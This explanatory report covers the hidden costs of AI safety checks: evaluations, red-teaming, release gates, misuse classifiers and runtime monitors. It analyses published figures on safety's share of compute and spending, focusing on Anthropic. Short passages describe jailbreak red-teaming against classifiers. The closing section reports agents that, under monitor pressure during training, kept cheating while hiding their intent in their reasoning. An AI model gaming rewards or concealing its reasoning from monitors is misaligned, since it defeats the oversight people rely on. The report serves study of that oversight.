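# The hidden costs of AI safety checks, and whether safety budgets survive cost pressure

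## What counts as a safety check, and which of its costs are hidden?

An AI safety check is any test, monitor, human review or release rule that a company uses to try to find or stop harmful behaviour in an AI system. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, run these checks from early in training until long after customers start using the model. The checks take chips, working hours and calendar time that could have gone into building a stronger model or serving more customers. This raises the question of whether a company will keep running them when money or chips run short. Answering it requires some agreement on which costs to count, and companies, journalists and researchers count different ones.

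### From training to use

Before training a new language model, a company can estimate how capable the model will be and whether it will come near a level the company has defined as risky. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) lists that estimate among the facts a company could share with the public or trusted partners. It also lists the compute the company expects to use (the amount of calculation, and by extension the chips that do it) and its plan for monitoring capabilities and risks during training.

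During training, staff run evaluations on saved copies of the unfinished model to test what it can do or tends to do. They might ask it for help with a dangerous pathogen, or give it a programming task and see whether it cheats. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, compares three companies' safety policies. All three provide for evaluations designed to draw out everything the model can do, typically during training, before deployment and after it. This takes effort, and a dangerous model can look harmless if testers don't try hard enough. One company framework that METR (2025) published sets some trigger points for "lighter-touch" evaluations and others for full ones, so knowing that a company evaluated its model isn't enough to know how much work it did.

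In red-teaming, the company pays people, on staff or on contract, to make the model misbehave by any means they can think of. Often they try to "jailbreak" it, which *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes as using adversarial prompts to get harmful text or instructions out of a system against its developer's intentions. Staff can rerun a fixed test on the next model fairly cheaply, but a red team has to do much of its work again for each model.

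Human review comes next, when people have to read the results, decide what they mean and write them up. Outside reviewers add to this work. When METR examined part of an Anthropic risk report, Anthropic gave it a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

The next kind of check is the release gate, a rule that nobody may train the model further, use it or release it until stated safety conditions hold. The policies that METR compared include conditions for halting development or deployment if the developer's protections fall short. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) notes that several companies have also promised safety cases, or similar documents, for future models that cross certain capability thresholds. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence,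 that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A gate needs almost no chips of its own, but it delays work when the conditions aren't met, and how much depends on how strictly the rule binds. In his blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls flexibility the fundamental design principle of Anthropic's current policy.

Once the model is in use, inside or outside the company, a runtime monitor screens its inputs, outputs or actions. The monitor is software, often another model. Anthropic runs monitors on its own AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little human help. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reported for Reuters that Anthropic screens every action before the agent carries it out, and that in August 2026 it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. That is more than 21,000 blocked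 decisions in a month. A separate system reads some of the records afterwards and flags one or two cases per thousand, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Screening actions in advance can slow the agent down, while reading the records later does not, but by then the harm may already have happened.

### What sits beside the checks

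A safety check applies a method to a particular model, while safety research looks for new methods. Anthropic's *Research* page lists teams doing both kinds of work, including an interpretability team that studies how language models work internally and a Frontier Red Team that stress-tests systems to learn what they can do. If Anthropic halved the interpretability team, its next model could still get the same testing, and the damage would come later, when testers needed a method that nobody had invented. Halving the red team would weaken testing immediately. If one "safety" budget line covered both teams, readers couldn't tell from it which kind of work had been cut.

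Training a model to behave well is part of making the product, not a check on it. Most of this work is called alignment, which the *Singapore Consensus* says researchers use in practice to mean ensuring that AI behaves as intended. It uses a separate word, assurance, for finding out whether a system performs as expected, and checks belong in that category. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that developers have excused themselves from the task of safety by treating "the system does what we meant" as though it were "the system is safe", when a system that meets a well-meant specification can still cause harm. If that is right, money spent on alignment training is no evidence of money spent on checks.

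Security and legal compliance are harder to classify. Security staff protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. Lawyers and engineers produce what regulators ask for. For example, *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) quotes Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, so someone has to count the operations. That counting is compliance work. But if a law also requires an evaluation, that evaluation is both a safety check and a legal duty, and a company can record its cost under either heading or, by mistake, under both.

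### Words for what a check costs

*Overhead* means the resources an activity needs beyond those that directly produce its output. A monitor that reads every chatbot answer is overhead because it doesn't produce the answers customers want. *Displaced work* is the work that the same resources would otherwise have done, such as a training experiment delayed because an evaluation used 500 chips for a week. *Opportunity cost* is the value of the best piece of displaced work. It is close to zero if those 500 chips would otherwise have been idle all week.

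The *shadow price* of a resource is what one more unit of it would be worth to the organisation. If a company has C chip-hours this quarter and V(C) is the most value it can get from them, the shadow price of a chip-hour is the slope dV/dC. This can be well above the price the company pays. Suppose a company rents chips at $3 an hour but, in the month before a launch, could turn every extra hour into $10 of value and can't get any more hours. An evaluation that uses 10,000 chip-hours then costs $30,000 in the accounts but $100,000 in work forgone. Such a gap can persist because companies often can't simply order more chips. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) explains that Anthropic has to book much of its capacity years ahead, before it knows what customers will need.

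*Ring-fencing* means reserving resources for one purpose so that nobody can move them in a budget round. For example, a company might set aside 5% of its research compute for evaluations and bar product managers from borrowing it. *Erosion* is a fall in the protection the checks give, whether or not the recorded budget falls. For example, if a testing team's budget stays the same while the number of models rises from two a year to six, each model gets a third as much attention.

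### Recorded and hidden costs

Some costs of safety checks, such as chips, salaries and contractors' fees, appear on invoices or payslips, though not necessarily as safety spending. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, which presumably includes the cost of the chips that ran its monitors.

Other costs don't appear in safety budgets, and delay is probably the largest of them. Anthropic disclosed in the same prospectus that it had put off training a powerful new model over security concerns. Its revenue in that half-year was $16.3 billion, or roughly $630 million a week. If a two-week delay to some product had cost it even 1% of its revenue for those weeks, that would be about $12.5 million, though part of that revenue would only be delayed, not lost. The company also acknowledged that new models could develop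 so quickly that it would not have enough time to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

Latency is the delay to a single request. When a monitor has to approve an action first, the user or agent may wait, and a slower product may lose customers without anyone connecting the loss to the monitor. Wrongly refused requests can also drive customers away unnoticed. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous biology will also block some students and vaccine researchers, who may go elsewhere. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz relays a list of costly choices that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company made, including "crazy aggressive bio filtering" and the delay of a model named Mythos. Amodei was answering a critic and had good reason to make the sacrifices look large. Mowshowitz accepts that the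 cost was substantial, but he thinks other considerations had forced the decision in several cases, so not all of the cost should be attributed to safety.

The most ordinary hidden cost is staff time, since the people who answer an outside reviewer's questions often have other jobs. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models and arranged interviews with its researchers for a METR study of how fast AI development was moving inside the company. Such interviews take researchers away from their research, but unless somebody keeps timesheets, the company still records their pay for that time as research spending.

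### The alignment tax

The older term "alignment tax", or "safety tax", covers part of this topic. It refers to what a developer gives up to make a system safe, but writers disagree about which kinds of loss it includes.

Technical papers usually measure the tax as lost performance. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as the general ability, such as problem solving or coding, that a model loses when developers fine-tune it (train it further) on safety data. The survey traces the idea back to image classifiers, which lost accuracy when researchers trained them to withstand deliberately misleading inputs. It cites an experiment by Huang and colleagues, who fine-tuned a large reasoning model on two safety datasets and found that the dataset that made the model safer also reduced its ability more. The survey's definition says that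 the loss comes "inevitably", so it already assumes that safety training reduces ability. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities from a different method, in which developers add synthetic data about AI behaviour to the model's early training. That paper also counts engineering complexity as part of the tax, reasonably, since developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique that fits into their existing training process.

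Economists tend to measure the tax in time. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes it as a burden of computation and time that slows development, and includes it in a model of two rivals racing to deploy a very powerful AI. The probability that the system turns out safe is π(τ) = 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research before deployment and λ is the rate at which that research pays off. With an invented λ of 0.5 per year, one year of work gives a 39% chance of a safe system, two years 63% and three years 78%, so each further year adds less than the one before. The curve is an assumption, and Tan acknowledges that it equates waiting with learning. A company that holds a model back for six months without testing it bears the full tax, but the delay makes the model no safer.

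The term "alignment tax" fits checks only loosely. A runtime monitor needn't make the underlying model any worse at mathematics, so its tax is zero under the performance definition, however many chips it uses. An evaluation doesn't change the model at all. The costs that matter for checks are mostly compute, staff and time, and the term is a poor guide to those unless the writer says what the tax is measured in.

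### One ledger, several safety shares

The safety share is the fraction of some stated total, such as compute or staff, that goes to safety work. The ledger below is for an invented company that used 1,000 units of compute last quarter. Its last three columns show which lines count as safety under narrow, middling and wide definitions.

| Use of compute | Units | Narrow | Middle | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
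| Evaluations and red-teaming | 10 | yes | yes | yes |
| Safety research | 20 | yes | yes | yes |
| Runtime monitors | 40 | no | yes | yes |
| Research that helps safety and capability alike | 50 | no | no | yes |
| Other research and development | 480 | no | no | no |
| Serving customers | 330 | no | no | no |
| Idle chips | 70 | no | no | no |
| **Safety share of all 1,000 units** | | **3%** | **7%** | **12%** |

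The 3% and 12% figures describe the same allocation of chips and differ only in what counts as safety. The company can also change the figure by changing the total it divides by. If it counts only the 560 units of research and development, leaving out chips that serve customers, run monitors or sit idle, the narrow definition's 3% becomes 5.4%. Evaluations, red-teaming and monitors, which are the actual checks, take 50 units, or 5% of the full total, but none of the three definitions gives that number. The ledger also omits all of the hidden costs.

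In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies regularly publish how they divide their compute. They would count anything that makes models even slightly more capable as capability work, even if it also helps safety, though they concede that a crisp definition is hard. In their made-up sample disclosure, classifiers that look for misuse take 4% of compute and research with little effect on capability takes another 4%. A reader could defend a safety share of 4% or 8%, or about 6% as a share of research compute alone. The sample includes evaluations under "internal inference", together with the company's own coding agents.

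Anthropic's September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, is a real example of how a company classifies safety work. Soni reports that when work advanced safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability work, which is cautious, though less strict than Dean and Larsen's rule. According to Infobae, the safety category included alignment, interpretability and evaluation. But Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, described that category's 6 to 12% of compute as going to "safety monitoring". Someone who read only that report would think runtime monitors used all of it.

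A broader definition of safety work can also hide a cut. Suppose the invented company halves its evaluations and red-teaming to 5 units next quarter, gives the freed chips to capability research, and switches from the narrow definition to the wide one. Its reported safety share would then rise from 3% to 11.5%.

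## How much do AI companies spend on safety?

Anthropic appears to be the only leading AI company that has published a measured figure for safety's share of its resources. On 17 September 2026, it disclosed that safety work had taken about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development (R&D) in a sample week, which ran from 13 to 20 July according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Soni reported that safety made up about 12% of the research that AI systems carried out themselves. For other companies, and for money rather than compute, outsiders have to make estimates from financial filings and lists of publications.

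### What the 6% and 12% measure

The 6% figure is the compute used for safety work divided by all the compute used for AI R&D. Both amounts exclude chips that served customers that week. The 12% figure is the same ratio for AI-driven research only.

Press accounts don't all agree on the two figures. Ghaffary combined them into a range. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gave the 12% as AI-driven research's share of all R&D compute, which would make it a measure of automation, not safety. EconoTimes is probably mistaken, because Soni, Mint, Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* and The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* all say both percentages refer to safety. Ghaffary's remark that the figure depended on the type of research also fits their reading. These outlets don't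 all seem to have copied Soni's Reuters story, which lacks Mint's exact dates and Business Today's caveat from Anthropic.

If the AI-driven research is a subset of the whole, the two percentages also limit how large it can have been. Safety work used 12% of the compute for AI-driven research but only 6% of all R&D compute, so AI-driven research can have used at most about half of all R&D compute. If it used a quarter, the safety work within it used 3% of all R&D compute. The other 3% was spread over the remaining 75%, so safety's share of that compute was 4%.

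Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) ask in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* whether automating AI research speeds up capabilities more than safety. Anthropic's 12% figure is mildly reassuring, because it means the company's AI-driven research leaned further towards safety than the rest of its research did. But the figure measures chip use rather than findings, and an agent could use thousands of chip-hours on evaluations that teach nobody anything.

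Anthropic had a practical reason for measuring compute, which it called "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). But compute is a poor measure of work done mostly by people, and Business Today reports that Anthropic concedes this about some safety research. For example, someone who spends a week reading a model's reasoning for signs of deception uses very little compute.

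That is one reason to think the 6% understates safety's share of Anthropic's research. Another is the company's rule of counting work as capability when it served safety and capability equally. But Anthropic sorted the work itself, which could have biased the figure upward. It plans to have outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor metrics like these, which would make later figures easier to trust.

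### What that might come to in dollars

Anthropic has drafted a prospectus for its planned share sale (form S-1, which American regulators require). Reuters saw a draft, and according to The Indian Express, Anthropic gave no dollar figure for safety research and said the returns on its safety investments were unclear. It also warned investors that safety research competes with model development for limited compute, money and skilled researchers.

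Anthropic filed the public version of its IPO paperwork on 26 October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* lists serving customers, R&D, and sales and marketing as the three main costs in the filing. Safety isn't one of them, so most safety spending is presumably counted under R&D, and readers can't tell how much it is. All of Anthropic's work uses one shared pool of chips, and the company doesn't say how it divides them.

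The missing number doesn't necessarily mean that the spending is small. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic is playing down its willingness to pay real costs for safety because it wants to sound as much like a normal business as possible. Such a company has a motive to leave out a large safety budget as well as a small one.

A rough estimate is still possible. Tom's Hardware puts Anthropic's compute for training, research and internal use at $5.93 billion or more in the first half of 2026. Six per cent of that is about $356 million, which is roughly $14 million a week and about 4% of the company's total compute bill of $8.95 billion.

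This estimate could easily be wrong by a wide margin. It applies figures from one week in July to the six months before it, and it assumes that an hour on a chip costs the same whatever the chip is doing. The $5.93 billion also includes internal use of Claude that Anthropic may not have counted as R&D, and the estimate leaves out salaries.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group that tracks the industry, has broken down the spending of Anthropic and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, but its breakdown has no category for safety.

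| Expense | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | $4,100m (42%) | $142m (45%) | $183m (59%) |
| Compute for serving customers | $2,700m (28%) | $38m (12%) | $9m (3%) |
| Staff | $2,900m (30%), with other costs | $48m (15%) | $72m (23%) |
| Other | in the line above | $86m (27%) | $48m (15%) |
| **Total** | **$9,700m** | **$314m** | **$312m** |

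The Chinese companies' figures come from their listing documents. Epoch took Anthropic's figures from press reports of the company's projections and calls the result "somewhat speculative". That caution is justified, because the draft prospectus put Anthropic's 2025 revenue at about $4.6 billion and its operating loss at $8.06 billion. Those figures imply costs of nearly $12.7 billion, about $3 billion more than Epoch's total.

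If the $356 million estimate is roughly right, Anthropic spent more on safety compute in half a year than either Chinese company spent in total over the periods shown. Even if MiniMax spent half its budget on safety, it would spend far less than Anthropic does by giving safety 6% of its research compute.

Epoch's figures also give some idea of how much salaries could change safety's share of spending. If all $2.9 billion of Anthropic's staff and other costs in 2025 went to researchers, a generous assumption, and 15% of them worked on safety (an invented number), safety staff would cost $435 million. Adding 6% of the $4.1 billion of R&D compute, or $246 million, brings safety to $681 million out of $7 billion, just under 10%. So a company can devote a much larger share of its researchers than of its compute to safety and still spend a modest share overall, because compute costs so much. Chan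 and colleagues propose tracking the capital share of AI R&D spending, which is roughly the part spent on compute and equipment instead of people. The higher it is, the closer safety's share of total spending will be to its share of compute.

People often compare a safety budget with "the cost of training the model", which can be very misleading. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, but only 9.6% of it on the final training runs for the models it released. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. Final runs made up 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. If OpenAI had spent $100 million on safety compute that year (another invented number), it could truthfully have described this as 2% of its R&D compute spending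 or as about 20% of its spending on final training runs.

Denain and Wu also warn that spending is an imperfect measure of how much computation gets done. Chips in research experiments tend to sit idle more than chips in a final training run, because jobs fail or wait for one another. Safety work is probably more like the experiments, in which case its share of computation is somewhat lower than its share of spending.

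### What the other companies publish

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI don't appear to have published a comparable figure, either as a share of compute or in money. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of its compute to safety research, but that was a promise about future spending and doesn't show how much it actually spent. Denain and Wu write that companies rarely disclose how they allocate compute for any purpose, and that listing documents have been their best source so far.

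Anthropic has argued that its competitors could publish the same measurements regularly, but according to Business Today, Anthropic also acknowledges that there is no standard method. Without one, a rival's figure of 8% wouldn't show that the rival did more than Anthropic. Dean and Larsen's proposal for audited compute disclosure would deal with part of this problem.

### Counting papers and people

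Direct data is scarce, so some people have counted what the companies publish. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), Lennart Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. A Google language model then estimated from the titles how likely each publication was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke rounded each safety probability to a yes or no and fitted a curve for each company to see how the share of safety publications changed over time.

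The results didn't match the companies' reputations. The share of safety publications was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind, and falling at Anthropic, where Finke describes a "very robust downwards trend". He concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company mostly dates from around 2023, though he allowed that its product side might have become more vocal while the real share of safety research stayed the same.

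The method has serious problems, and Finke acknowledges several of them. It counts a short blog post the same as a year-long project. A paper in an index also isn't equivalent to a post on a company's front page, so he advises discounting the gap between Google DeepMind and the other two companies. He also notes that the companies' confidence intervals overlap or nearly do, which makes any ranking uncertain.

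A reader of the cross-posted version pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke's program seems to have missed. Finke agreed that he would need to add it. The omission could matter a good deal for the downward trend, because if Anthropic moved its safety posts to that blog over the years, the count would fall even if the amount of research didn't.

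Another commenter objected that companies publish little of their work on frontier language models. Finke replied that he would have expected to see at least the successful results after six months or so. The commenter answered that companies rarely share research that helps to improve their best models, though many still publish safety work. A company could therefore put nine tenths of its effort into capability research, keep nearly all of it secret, and appear from its publications to work mostly on safety. Publications can also understate a company's safety work. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science that has nothing to do with language models, which lowers the safety share of its publications. Finke relays complaints from safety researchers there about getting permission to publish, which would lower that share further.

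The count is decent evidence of what the companies choose to show the public, but it is a very weak measure of spending. The decline in Anthropic's count isn't enough to conclude that the company cut its safety research.

Companies don't regularly publish dated staff counts that separate safety from other work, so it is hard to use headcount instead of spending. Even a good count would leave out contractors and borrowed staff. It would also depend on whether an engineer who builds both evaluations and products counts as one safety person, half of one or none. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking how researchers divide their time, which would better account for such mixed roles.

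Headcount is also becoming a worse guide to how much work gets done. Soni reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. A staff count would be the same whether a 50-person safety team gained 1,000 agents or the capability teams got them all.

### Why one week can't show a trend

Anthropic has published only one measurement, covering a single week, so it can't show a trend. A second week wouldn't help much, because safety work probably comes in bursts. Companies run more evaluations just before a release, and a large training run can occupy many of the chips for weeks and then free them all at once.

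Measuring a company's safety spending in a single week can be misleading. Suppose a hypothetical company releases a model every ten weeks. It uses 4% of its research compute for safety in each of the first eight weeks and 14% in the last two, when testers are busy with the new model, for an average of 6%. Someone who sampled one week would get either 4% or 14%. Someone who compared a week from each period could report that safety's share had more than tripled or fallen by more than two-thirds, depending on which week came first, even though the company's ten-week pattern hadn't changed.

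Anthropic's actual swings in safety work may be smaller. The Indian Express quotes its draft prospectus on the need for a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases, and when releases overlap, the busy weeks for one model fall in the quiet weeks for another. The company intends to publish its measurements regularly, so outsiders may eventually be able to check this, provided the figures cover several releases and use the same definition of safety work throughout.

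### A smaller share of a larger total

Even if those figures, once available, show that safety's share is falling, spending on safety could still be rising fast. Safety compute is sR, where R is research compute and s is safety's share of it, so it grows whenever R grows by a larger factor than s shrinks.

Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's compute for training, research and internal use cost at least $1.20 billion in the first half of 2025 and $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026. In the example below, the 6% safety share is the July figure, but the 10% share for 2025 is invented because nobody has published the real one.

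| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, research and internal use | $1,200m | $5,930m | 4.9 times |
| Safety share | 10% | 6% | |
| Safety compute | $120m | $356m | 3.0 times |
| Everything else | $1,080m | $5,574m | 5.2 times |

In this example, a critic could correctly say that Anthropic had cut safety's share by 40%, and the company could correctly reply that it had tripled its safety spending. That spending would have fallen only if the share had dropped from 10% to below about 2%.

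Whether the absolute amount of safety compute matters more than its share of the company's total depends on what the compute is for. A team studying how models represent their goals can run about three times as many experiments on three times the compute, whatever the rest of the company is doing. A runtime monitor, however, has to keep up with the activity it monitors. If agents take five times as many actions while the monitor's compute only triples, each action gets 60% as much scrutiny as before, unless the monitor has become more efficient.

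AI companies are growing so fast that it will be hard to keep safety's share of their spending from falling. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is tripling each year. Even if a safety team at Anthropic doubled its compute every year, its share of the company's compute would halve every year.

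Safety's share of research compute can also rise when safety gets no extra compute. In Dean and Larsen's sample disclosures, a company that agrees to slow down cuts capability research from 66% of its compute to 20% and uses much of its compute to serve customers. If a company with 100 units of research compute, 6 of them for safety, moves 50 units from capability research to serving customers, safety still has 6 units but its share rises from 6% to 12%. Anthropic expects its published measurements to shift if the industry coordinates on a slower pace.

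## What does each kind of check cost to run?

A company's safety spending includes both roughly fixed costs and costs that grow with use. Testers evaluate a new model a limited number of times, so evaluation costs about the same whether the model ends up with a thousand users or a hundred million. A runtime monitor costs a little every time somebody uses the model.

For a monitor, the cost over a month or a year is roughly

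C = V·s + F·r + A·w

V is the number of messages or actions the monitor screens, and s is the cost of screening one. F is the number it flags, and r is the cost of reviewing a flag. A is the number of false alarms, and w is the value of the work each false alarm stops.

Suppose a company uses a monitor to screen a million chatbot messages at a tenth of a cent each, which costs $1,000. The monitor flags 1,000 messages, and staff review each one at a cost of $5, or $5,000 in total. If 900 of the flags are false alarms and each costs the company $2 in lost business, that adds $1,800. Staff review only one message in a thousand, but their time makes up nearly two-thirds of the $7,800 total.

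### Evaluations

Almost all of an evaluation's cost is fixed for each model, because there is no stream of traffic to screen. Testers have to build the tasks and run the model on them. They may also pay people to attempt the same tasks as a human baseline, and pay experts to grade the answers.

Model runs are the easiest of these to price, because anyone can multiply the number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) by the list price. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) does this for three standard tests: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), a set of competition mathematics problems, and SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software). Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year, while the price of running the record-holding model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. The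 latter rose because newer models were bigger and wrote much more reasoning before answering.

Computation can get cheaper while better scores get more expensive. If a unit of computation becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation, the better score costs ten times more. Safety testers mostly face the rising price because they want to know the most that a new model can do, and they can't learn that by getting last year's performance for less money.

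Some individual tests are expensive. Gundlach and colleagues report that running SWE-bench Verified on certain models costs thousands of dollars, and that another research team spent $5,000 testing how well GPT-4 handled long documents. In late 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model, at a high setting, on abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI. If the price of that performance fell as fast as prices did on the other tests, it would drop to between $30 and $120 per task after two years, but a company testing a new model at full strength might still pay thousands.

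The estimate for record-holding models is rough because it seems to rest on only five to seven models per test. It uses list prices, but a developer runs its own model on its own or rented chips. It also covers only one run of each test, whereas Epoch AI, which supplied the test results, often ran a test 8 to 16 times on the same model.

Testers could save money by capping spending on each run, but they might miss some of the model's abilities. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running GPQA-Diamond constant, scores improved only about half as fast over time. The effect was much smaller for mathematics and software. It is also a correlation across many models, so testers can't use it to predict how much a particular model would gain from a larger budget.

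Longer tasks increase every part of the cost. The example below compares 50 fifteen-minute tasks with 50 eight-hour tasks. It uses invented quantities and assumes everyone involved earns $100 an hour.

| Item | Fifteen-minute tasks | Eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Building the tasks (4 or 40 hours each) | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Human baselines (three people per task) | $3,750 | $120,000 |
| Model runs (ten per task, at $1 or $50 each) | $500 | $25,000 |
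| Expert grading (six minutes or one hour per run) | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| **Total** | **$29,250** | **$395,000** |

An eight-hour task usually needs a working environment with files and software, and the builders have to check that the model can't reach the answer by a shortcut. The people who set the baseline have to work for the full eight hours, and some will give up, so the testers may need to hire more of them. Graders have more to read. Model runs also become more expensive because an agent reprocesses much of its earlier work at every step. Gundlach and colleagues found that this repeated text, which providers discount, made up a significant part of the cost of running SWE-bench Verified but a negligible part for GPQA-Diamond.

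The testers can reuse the tasks and the baselines until models become too good for them. They have to pay for runs and grading again with each new model, at $75,000 for the long tasks. If the price of the runs triples every year, which is the low end of the range for record-holding models, it rises from $25,000 to $225,000 in two years, more than the tasks cost to build. At the high end, it reaches $450,000 in one year.

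Prices like these also limit who can do the testing. Gundlach and colleagues warn that small academic groups can no longer afford some of the newer tests, which leaves more of the work to well-funded private firms and, presumably, to the developers themselves.

### Misuse classifiers

A misuse classifier is a runtime monitor that looks for dangerous requests and answers, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon. Anthropic has published costs for two versions of its own, called Constitutional Classifiers. It trains them from a "constitution", a written list of what to allow and block.

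In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) put one classifier on the user's message and another on the model's answer. The answer classifier updates its score with every token, so it can stop an answer partway through. The two classifiers together added 23.7% to the compute needed to answer users and raised the share of requests refused by 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests, the model refused more than 95% of attempts to get around its safeguards, compared with 14% without the classifiers.

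Testing the system with people was a large fixed cost. Anthropic invited 405 participants to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a successful method. By the team's central estimate, participants spent 4,720 hours on it, which would cost $472,000 at $100 an hour. Anthropic may have paid much less, because the reward depended on success. The prototype also refused far more requests than the later version, which is the source of the 23.7% and 0.38 figures. The team tested that later version automatically, so the paper doesn't show that it would have held up equally well against 405 people.

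A year later, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) cut compute to 3.5% of what the previous generation of classifiers used, mainly by running the compute-intensive classifier on only a minority of the traffic.

Their arithmetic is easy to follow. In an intermediate design, a small classifier screened every conversation and passed about 10% of them to a full one. The small classifier cost about a third as much as the full one, so the average cost per conversation, in units of one full screening, was

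1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

About 77% of that went on the small classifier, most of it spent reading harmless conversations. For the final design, the team replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, which is a simple weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model has already computed while writing its answer. The paper estimates that a probe on one public model would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against 8 billion for a small separate classifier. That makes the probe almost free. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to the full classifier, so the average cost becomes

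0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055

This is about an eighth of 0.43, which matches the saving the paper reports.

The 3.5% is a percentage of the older classifiers' cost, not of the cost of running the model. If the older classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, the new ones add about 0.8%. This figure is approximate because the older system in the 2026 comparison wasn't quite the one that Sharma and colleagues had described. The 2026 paper's headline claim of a 40-fold saving compares the final system with a different experimental design, which cost 50% more than the previous generation.

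The new system's refusal rate was 0.05% in a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, down from 0.38% the year before. The 2026 paper measured the previous generation at 0.073%, so most of the improvement came before the new system. The intermediate design with the small classifier refused only 0.036% of requests. Anthropic saved a lot of compute by moving from that design to the one that uses the least compute, but accepted about 140 more refusals per million requests.

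The formula shows whether that was a good trade. Suppose, using invented amounts, that a million requests cost $10,000 to answer and each refusal loses $1 of business. In practice, some refusals are correct and lose no business worth keeping. The middle term is zero because nobody reviews the flags.

| | 2025 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Screening compute | $2,370 | about $83 |
| Refusals | $3,800 | $500 |
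| **Total** | **$6,170** | **about $583** |

Refusals are the larger cost in both columns and make up about 86% of the total in the 2026 system. Reducing the total cost further would require making the classifier more accurate, since there is hardly any compute left to save.

The cheaper system doesn't appear to be any less protective. Red-teamers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with the three or four they would have found at the previous generation's rate. One case is too few to prove that the new system is stronger. A budget that tracked only compute, however, would show a cut of more than 96% in spending on this check.

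Fixed costs offset part of the saving. A probe uses the internal numbers of one particular model, so engineers have to fit a new one for each model they release, whereas a separate classifier reads ordinary text and can guard several models. The red-teaming, an estimated 1,736 hours this time, is also a fixed cost because it doesn't depend on how many people use the product.

### Reasoning monitors

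Many current models reason in ordinary language, in what is called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor can read this reasoning for signs that the model is planning to cheat. This is an ordinary screening cost, and it rises with the amount the model writes. But the monitoring is only useful if the reasoning still reveals what the model is doing, and keeping it that way adds a further cost. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, calls this the "monitorability tax".

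The researchers tested whether a monitor could help train agents as well as catch cheating. They added its verdict to the training reward, so that an agent scored worse if its reasoning looked like cheating. A small amount of this pressure made the agents more capable and better behaved. Under stronger pressure, the agents still cheated at a significant rate but hid their intentions in what they wrote, which the researchers say is difficult to detect. They conclude that developers may have to avoid putting strong training pressure on the reasoning, and the tax is whatever improvement they give up by doing so.

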